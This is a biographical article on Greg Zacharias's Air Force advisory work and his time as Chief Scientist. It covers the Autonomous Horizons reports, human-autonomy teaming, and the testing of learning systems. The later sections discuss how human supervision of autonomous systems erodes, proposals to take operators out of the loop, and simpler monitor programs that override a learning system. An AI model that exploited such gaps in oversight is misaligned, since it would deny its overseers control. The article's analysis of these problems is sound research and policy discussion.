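The client was the Air Force, which Zacharias also advised through the Scientific Advisory Board. The board is an independent federal advisory committee with 50 members, according to Defense News' *A Smarter, Deadlier UAV* (2015). He was at Charles River Analytics for all eight of his years on the board and all nine summer studies.

By 2008 he had chaired board studies on managing the missions of unmanned aircraft and on human systems integration, the practice of designing equipment around the people who will use it. He later chaired *Operating Next-Generation Remotely Piloted Aircraft for Irregular Warfare*, a study of drones in conflicts with insurgents and similar forces. ITIF lists what appears to be the same study as "Future Operations Concepts for Unmanned Aircraft Systems". The study is missing from his 2008 biography, so it probably dates from between then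 and 2015. His biographies don't include its findings on crews, control stations or communications. The board's 2015 drone study, which Defense News covered, addressed a different problem, how to survive in contested environments, and recommended better situation awareness, automation and weapons.

His advisory work was close to his company's business. The National Academies' *Biographical Sketches of Committee Members and Staff* records that he reviewed the Air Force Research Laboratory's programmes in information systems and human effectiveness, and his company had a division called Human Effectiveness. He also sat on the board of the Small Business Technology Coalition. The Air Force paid for the 2008 study, which recommended more research of the kind both chairs' companies did and recommended that smaller laboratories in industry be able to take part.

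None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and these sources contain no accusation that he used an advisory post to win work. The National Academies printed both chairs' employers at the front of the report and had outside experts review it before release. Ten of the other eleven committee members worked at universities. The Air Force contract his company announced in 2014 came from the Life Cycle Management Center, not the laboratory whose programmes he had reviewed, and he may have left the board by then.

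The arrangement had an advantage for the Air Force, since people who have built such models know where those models fail. The risk was that an adviser, even an honest one, would see his own field as the one most in need of money.

Different disclosure rules covered the two kinds of advice. The National Academies must publicly disclose any relevant conflict of interest they cannot avoid when choosing a committee. Outside experts on a federal board such as the SAB normally serve as special government employees. They must stay out of matters that would affect their own or their employer's finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies, and they usually file a confidential financial disclosure. If Zacharias served on the usual terms, the public cannot check what he declared or whether he ever recused himself.

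## What did he do as Air Force Chief Scientist and then in Pentagon testing?

Zacharias started at the Pentagon in June 2015, succeeding Mica Endsley, who had proposed the three-level definition of situation awareness. General Mark Welsh, then the Air Force's chief of staff, told Haux that he valued having an independent voice in the post. Zacharias said he hoped to bring the people who did the service's daily work closer to its scientists.

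The Chief Scientist has little direct power. The office advises and doesn't make official policy, according to a notice in the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from Endsley's tenure. Other people controlled the research money. In October 2015, the assistant secretary for acquisition, William LaPlante, told the Air Force Research Laboratory what to emphasise in its 2018 budget. Zacharias told Congress this in written answers published in the House Armed Services Committee's *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (2016). His staff seems to have been tiny. In the acknowledgements of his 2019 book, he thanks an executive assistant and two colonels who served in turn as his military assistant.

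### What he wanted the Air Force to do

In a February 2016 interview with Defense News, Zacharias named five technologies he was working on: hypersonics, directed energy, remotely piloted aircraft, nanotechnology and autonomy. Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could reach targets from beyond the range of modern air defences. He expected a missile first and a surveillance aircraft later. Lasers appealed to him because a defender could answer an expensive missile with a cheap pulse of power, without running out of its own missiles. He hoped nanotechnology would produce materials that could be both part of an aircraft's structure and its antenna.

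Zacharias regarded autonomy as a way to improve other systems. In Air Force usage, autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions toward a goal without step-by-step human direction. He told a House subcommittee in November 2015 that the important advances were in the "brain" between the sensors and the motors. That brain could just as well sit in a command centre, helping people plan, as in the vehicle most people think of. He called this "autonomy at rest", a phrase he credited to Craig Fields, a former director of DARPA.

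His main example was surveillance video. Drones produced thousands of hours of it, and people searched it by eye for suspects. Zacharias thought machine vision could do much of that work. He also expected that operators would no longer fly aboard JSTARS, a radar aircraft that tracked vehicles on the ground. The aircraft would carry sensors and perhaps some processing, and the rest of the work would be done on the ground.

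Coming from a small company, Zacharias found the Pentagon slow, and he told Defense News that the Air Force couldn't spend decades developing a weapon. He told Congress about a research project to develop a cheap strike drone with a deliberately short life. The Air Force would replace these drones instead of spending years modifying them. He warned that this approach would also require changes to purchasing, training and airworthiness rules.

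Throughout his testimony, Zacharias emphasized human-autonomy teaming, in which people and autonomous systems share tasks and can take over from each other. He wanted airmen to remain central to critical mission decisions. The Pentagon was also moving toward such teaming at the time. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work had just called human-machine collaboration and combat teaming the "big idea" behind his strategy for keeping a technological lead over rivals.

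The best working example was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. It does nothing while the pilot flies normally. If it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes the controls, puts the aircraft on a safe path and hands control back. In his prepared statement in *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*, Zacharias (2015) credited it with saving two pilots by then.

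The pilots the system was meant to save also had to trust it. The Air Force Research Laboratory spent two years interviewing and observing test pilots, engineers and managers to learn what made them trust it, then began a four-year study of pilots' experience with it in service. Zacharias expected the results to help with a similar system for the F-35 and, eventually, with uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters.

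### *Autonomous Horizons*

Endsley wrote the first volume of *Autonomous Horizons*, which the Chief Scientist's office published in the summer of 2015, just as Zacharias took over. It described people and machines that would share goals and an understanding of the situation, and pass tasks back and forth as conditions changed. In an interview with Air & Space Forces Magazine before the report came out, she estimated that uncrewed aircraft could escort fighters and carry extra weapons for them within five to ten years. A nearer-term use was to let drones continue their missions after losing contact with the ground.

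Zacharias promised Congress two more volumes, a second on the science of machine perception and intelligence and a third on infrastructure such as communications, cyber security and command systems. The second, subtitled *The Way Forward*, came out in March 2019, after he had left the post. It also includes some material on infrastructure, with recommendations on software architecture, data storage and computing power. It is unclear whether the third volume ever appeared.

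Zacharias is the only person named on the second volume's title page, but its documentation page also lists three co-authors from the Air Force's research laboratory and its graduate school. He also thanked more than two dozen other contributors. The volume's ideas are therefore best read as the work of a group, with Zacharias as lead author.

*Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) starts from how a commander works with a capable subordinate, instead of formally defining autonomy. The commander says what to do and what not to do, and perhaps why, but doesn't have to say how. *Autonomous Horizons* then sets out what a machine would need to take such orders, under the headings of proficiency, trust and flexibility.

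Proficiency means doing the job well in the conditions the machine will meet. Designers usually pick the best method for the conditions they expect, but that method may fail in other conditions, especially when an enemy is trying to make it fail. The proposed remedy is to give the machine several ways of solving a problem and let it choose among them. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, combined hundreds of small question-answering programs. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

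The paper's goal for trust is that people rely on a machine as much as it deserves and no more. The machine can help by monitoring its own condition and surroundings and telling its human partner when it is likely to perform poorly. Suppose a program identifies vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent of the time in haze, and one day in five is hazy. An operator who knows only the program's average, 88 per cent, will trust it slightly too little on clear days and far too much on hazy ones. If the program reports haze, the operator can adjust.

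A flexible machine can change its task, its method and its rank. The F-16's collision-avoidance system changes rank when it takes over from the pilot, since it is the pilot's subordinate until then. In an imagined example of a change of task, a team of drones patrols Russia's border with an independent Crimea. When an attack begins, some of the drones switch from surveillance to defence and call for a cyberattack on a nearby radar. After missiles hit a city, they look for survivors and test the water.

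The recommendations are mostly about organisation. The research laboratory would set up an Autonomy Capabilities Team of about 30 people under a colonel, because projects that cut across its departments rarely had anyone with the authority to run them. The team would follow rules adapted from Lockheed's Skunk Works, the small group that built the Air Force's first jet fighter, and would spend 90 per cent of its personnel budget on the product itself. The Air Force would increase its AI workforce tenfold over four years. Developers would test ideas in war games, then in simulations, then as prototypes, and revise the requirements as they learned.

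The most ambitious proposal was a "Knowledge Platform" to connect whoever collects information with whoever can interpret it and whoever can act on it, much as Uber connects passengers with drivers. The comparison is loose because Uber's customers have reliable phone service, while an enemy will try to jam the Air Force's links. The proposal acknowledges that it assumes much better connections than the service had.

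*Autonomous Horizons* also admits a more serious gap. Nobody in the Air Force had yet measured how much autonomous systems would improve the chances of a mission's success, or compared the benefit with that of other technologies. Its case for a large benefit rests on expert judgement and on commercial successes such as speech recognition. A reviewer for Air University Press praised the volume as a needed reference work, but the same press had published it.

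### Can people supervise these machines, and can they keep up?

People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works. Endsley had made this point in the first volume, and Zacharias and his co-authors repeat her list of problems. Operators lose track of the situation when a machine handles it, so they respond poorly when they have to take over. Airlines learned this in the 1990s from highly automated cockpits, and carmakers were learning it too. Decision aids can also slow people down without making them more accurate, because they have to judge whether the advice is good.

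Calling the machine a teammate doesn't solve this. A more reliable machine gives its human partner fewer chances to practise, and its remaining failures are likely to be unusual ones. Zacharias proposed better design and joint training. He told the House subcommittee that a merely adequate system that can explain itself might be preferable to an optimal one. That is sensible for planning a mission over several hours, but an explanation takes time to read and is of little use in an emergency.

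The F-16 system avoids the problem by reversing the usual roles. The pilot flies and the computer monitors, which suits both, because a computer's attention doesn't lapse. The system works so well partly because its task is simpler than most military decisions. The danger, hitting the ground, is easy to define, and almost any pull-up is better than a crash.

The other objection is that people are too slow. Zacharias accepted this for cyber defence, telling Congress that even a correct decision may come too late if it takes more than a few milliseconds. He wrote that the Air Force was moving from a person "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, to a person "on the loop", who supervises while computers do more of the work. To show what machines could do, he cited the June 2015 qualifying round of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated systems that find and repair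 software flaws. The systems patched most of the flaws in the first two hours of the 24-hour event and found some in the software that its developers had not known about.

By 2019 he and his co-authors had gone further and suggested taking the operator out of the loop in cyber defence. They also criticised the Air Force's official vision for 2035, in which human battle managers would control large numbers of self-coordinating vehicles. They called that vision "probably upside down" and wanted autonomous systems to play a central part in managing the battle as well.

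This is hard to reconcile with keeping airmen at the centre of critical decisions, unless people make those decisions in advance. A commander could set the goal and the limits, and the machine could then act at its own speed. The scheme of "what, what not and why" would work roughly this way in practice. But approving a set of rules in the morning gives a person much less control over an afternoon strike than approving the strike itself. In the Crimea story, firing weapons would "likely" still need a person's approval. The paper doesn't explain what should happen if waiting for approval would lose the battle.

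Zacharias also left open who would be responsible for a mistake. When Representative James Langevin asked how the chain of command would work for increasingly autonomous weapons, Zacharias said the question was somewhat outside his scope, and talked about trust, natural interfaces and training. His fellow witnesses were more direct. Frank Kelley of the Navy said a commander would be held accountable, and Jonathan Bornstein of the Army Research Laboratory predicted liability would become a major issue.

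The aim has outlasted his term. In *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, an Air & Space Forces Association panel on AI agents, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey summed up his five-year vision as "high trust human machine teams". Colonel Timothy Helfrich expected crewed and uncrewed aircraft to be flying together at scale within that time.

### Testing machines that learn

Zacharias moved to DOT&E in 2018 as its chief scientist. Developmental testing checks whether a weapon meets its specifications, usually with the engineers who built it close at hand, while operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use it successfully in combat-like conditions. The armed services carry out the operational tests, and DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

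Zacharias's views on testing autonomous systems are clear mainly from his Air Force years, when he gave Congress four reasons why it is difficult. AIAA's profile doesn't describe his later work in Pentagon testing, and the testing office's reports from those years aren't evidence of his views unless they name him.

The first is that complex software can behave in ways its designers did not expect, and nobody can test it under all foreseeable conditions. The second is the number of situations the system may meet. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, jamming or a damaged sensor, produce more than a billion combinations. At one test per second, running them all would take 34 years. The third is that the system works with people, so many of the tests have to run in real time with a human operator, which leaves time for far fewer tests.

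The fourth is learning. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 flights, testers need about 30,000 flights in a row without one. If the system learns as it flies, its behaviour may change during testing, which makes the early flights weaker evidence of how it will behave in combat. Zacharias told Congress that such systems would need retesting, and possibly recertification, as they gained experience.

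Running two copies of the same program doesn't protect an aircraft either, because a logical error that defeats one will defeat the other in the same circumstances. Engineers often fit two of a critical part because, if each fails independently on one flight in 1,000, both will fail together on about one flight in a million. Zacharias and his co-authors concluded that, because duplicate software lacks this protection, more of the proof must come from testing, which can't provide enough.

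Werner Dahm, an earlier Chief Scientist, had already told a conference that the Air Force had no way to verify highly adaptable, highly autonomous systems, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By 2015 researchers were trying several approaches, including licensing a machine as the Air Force licenses a pilot, based on its record. Examiners can't test a pilot in every situation either, but they can assume that the pilot sees the world much as other people do. Zacharias and his co-authors give the example of an AI that confidently mistakes a school bus for an ostrich, an error no examiner would think to check for. A good test record is therefore a weaker guide to how a machine will handle the unexpected than to how a person will.

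Another approach is to have a simpler program monitor the learning system during use and override it when it is about to do something forbidden, much as the F-16's collision-avoidance system overrides a pilot. Testers can then concentrate on the simpler program. This is promising when engineers can define the forbidden outcome exactly, as with flying into a hillside. It helps much less with a rule such as "do not attack civilians", because the safety program would have to solve the same hard problem as the learning system, which is recognising civilians.

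Zacharias is now at Pasteur Labs and also leads the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' work on aerospace research and development. DOT&E has shrunk since he left. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size.
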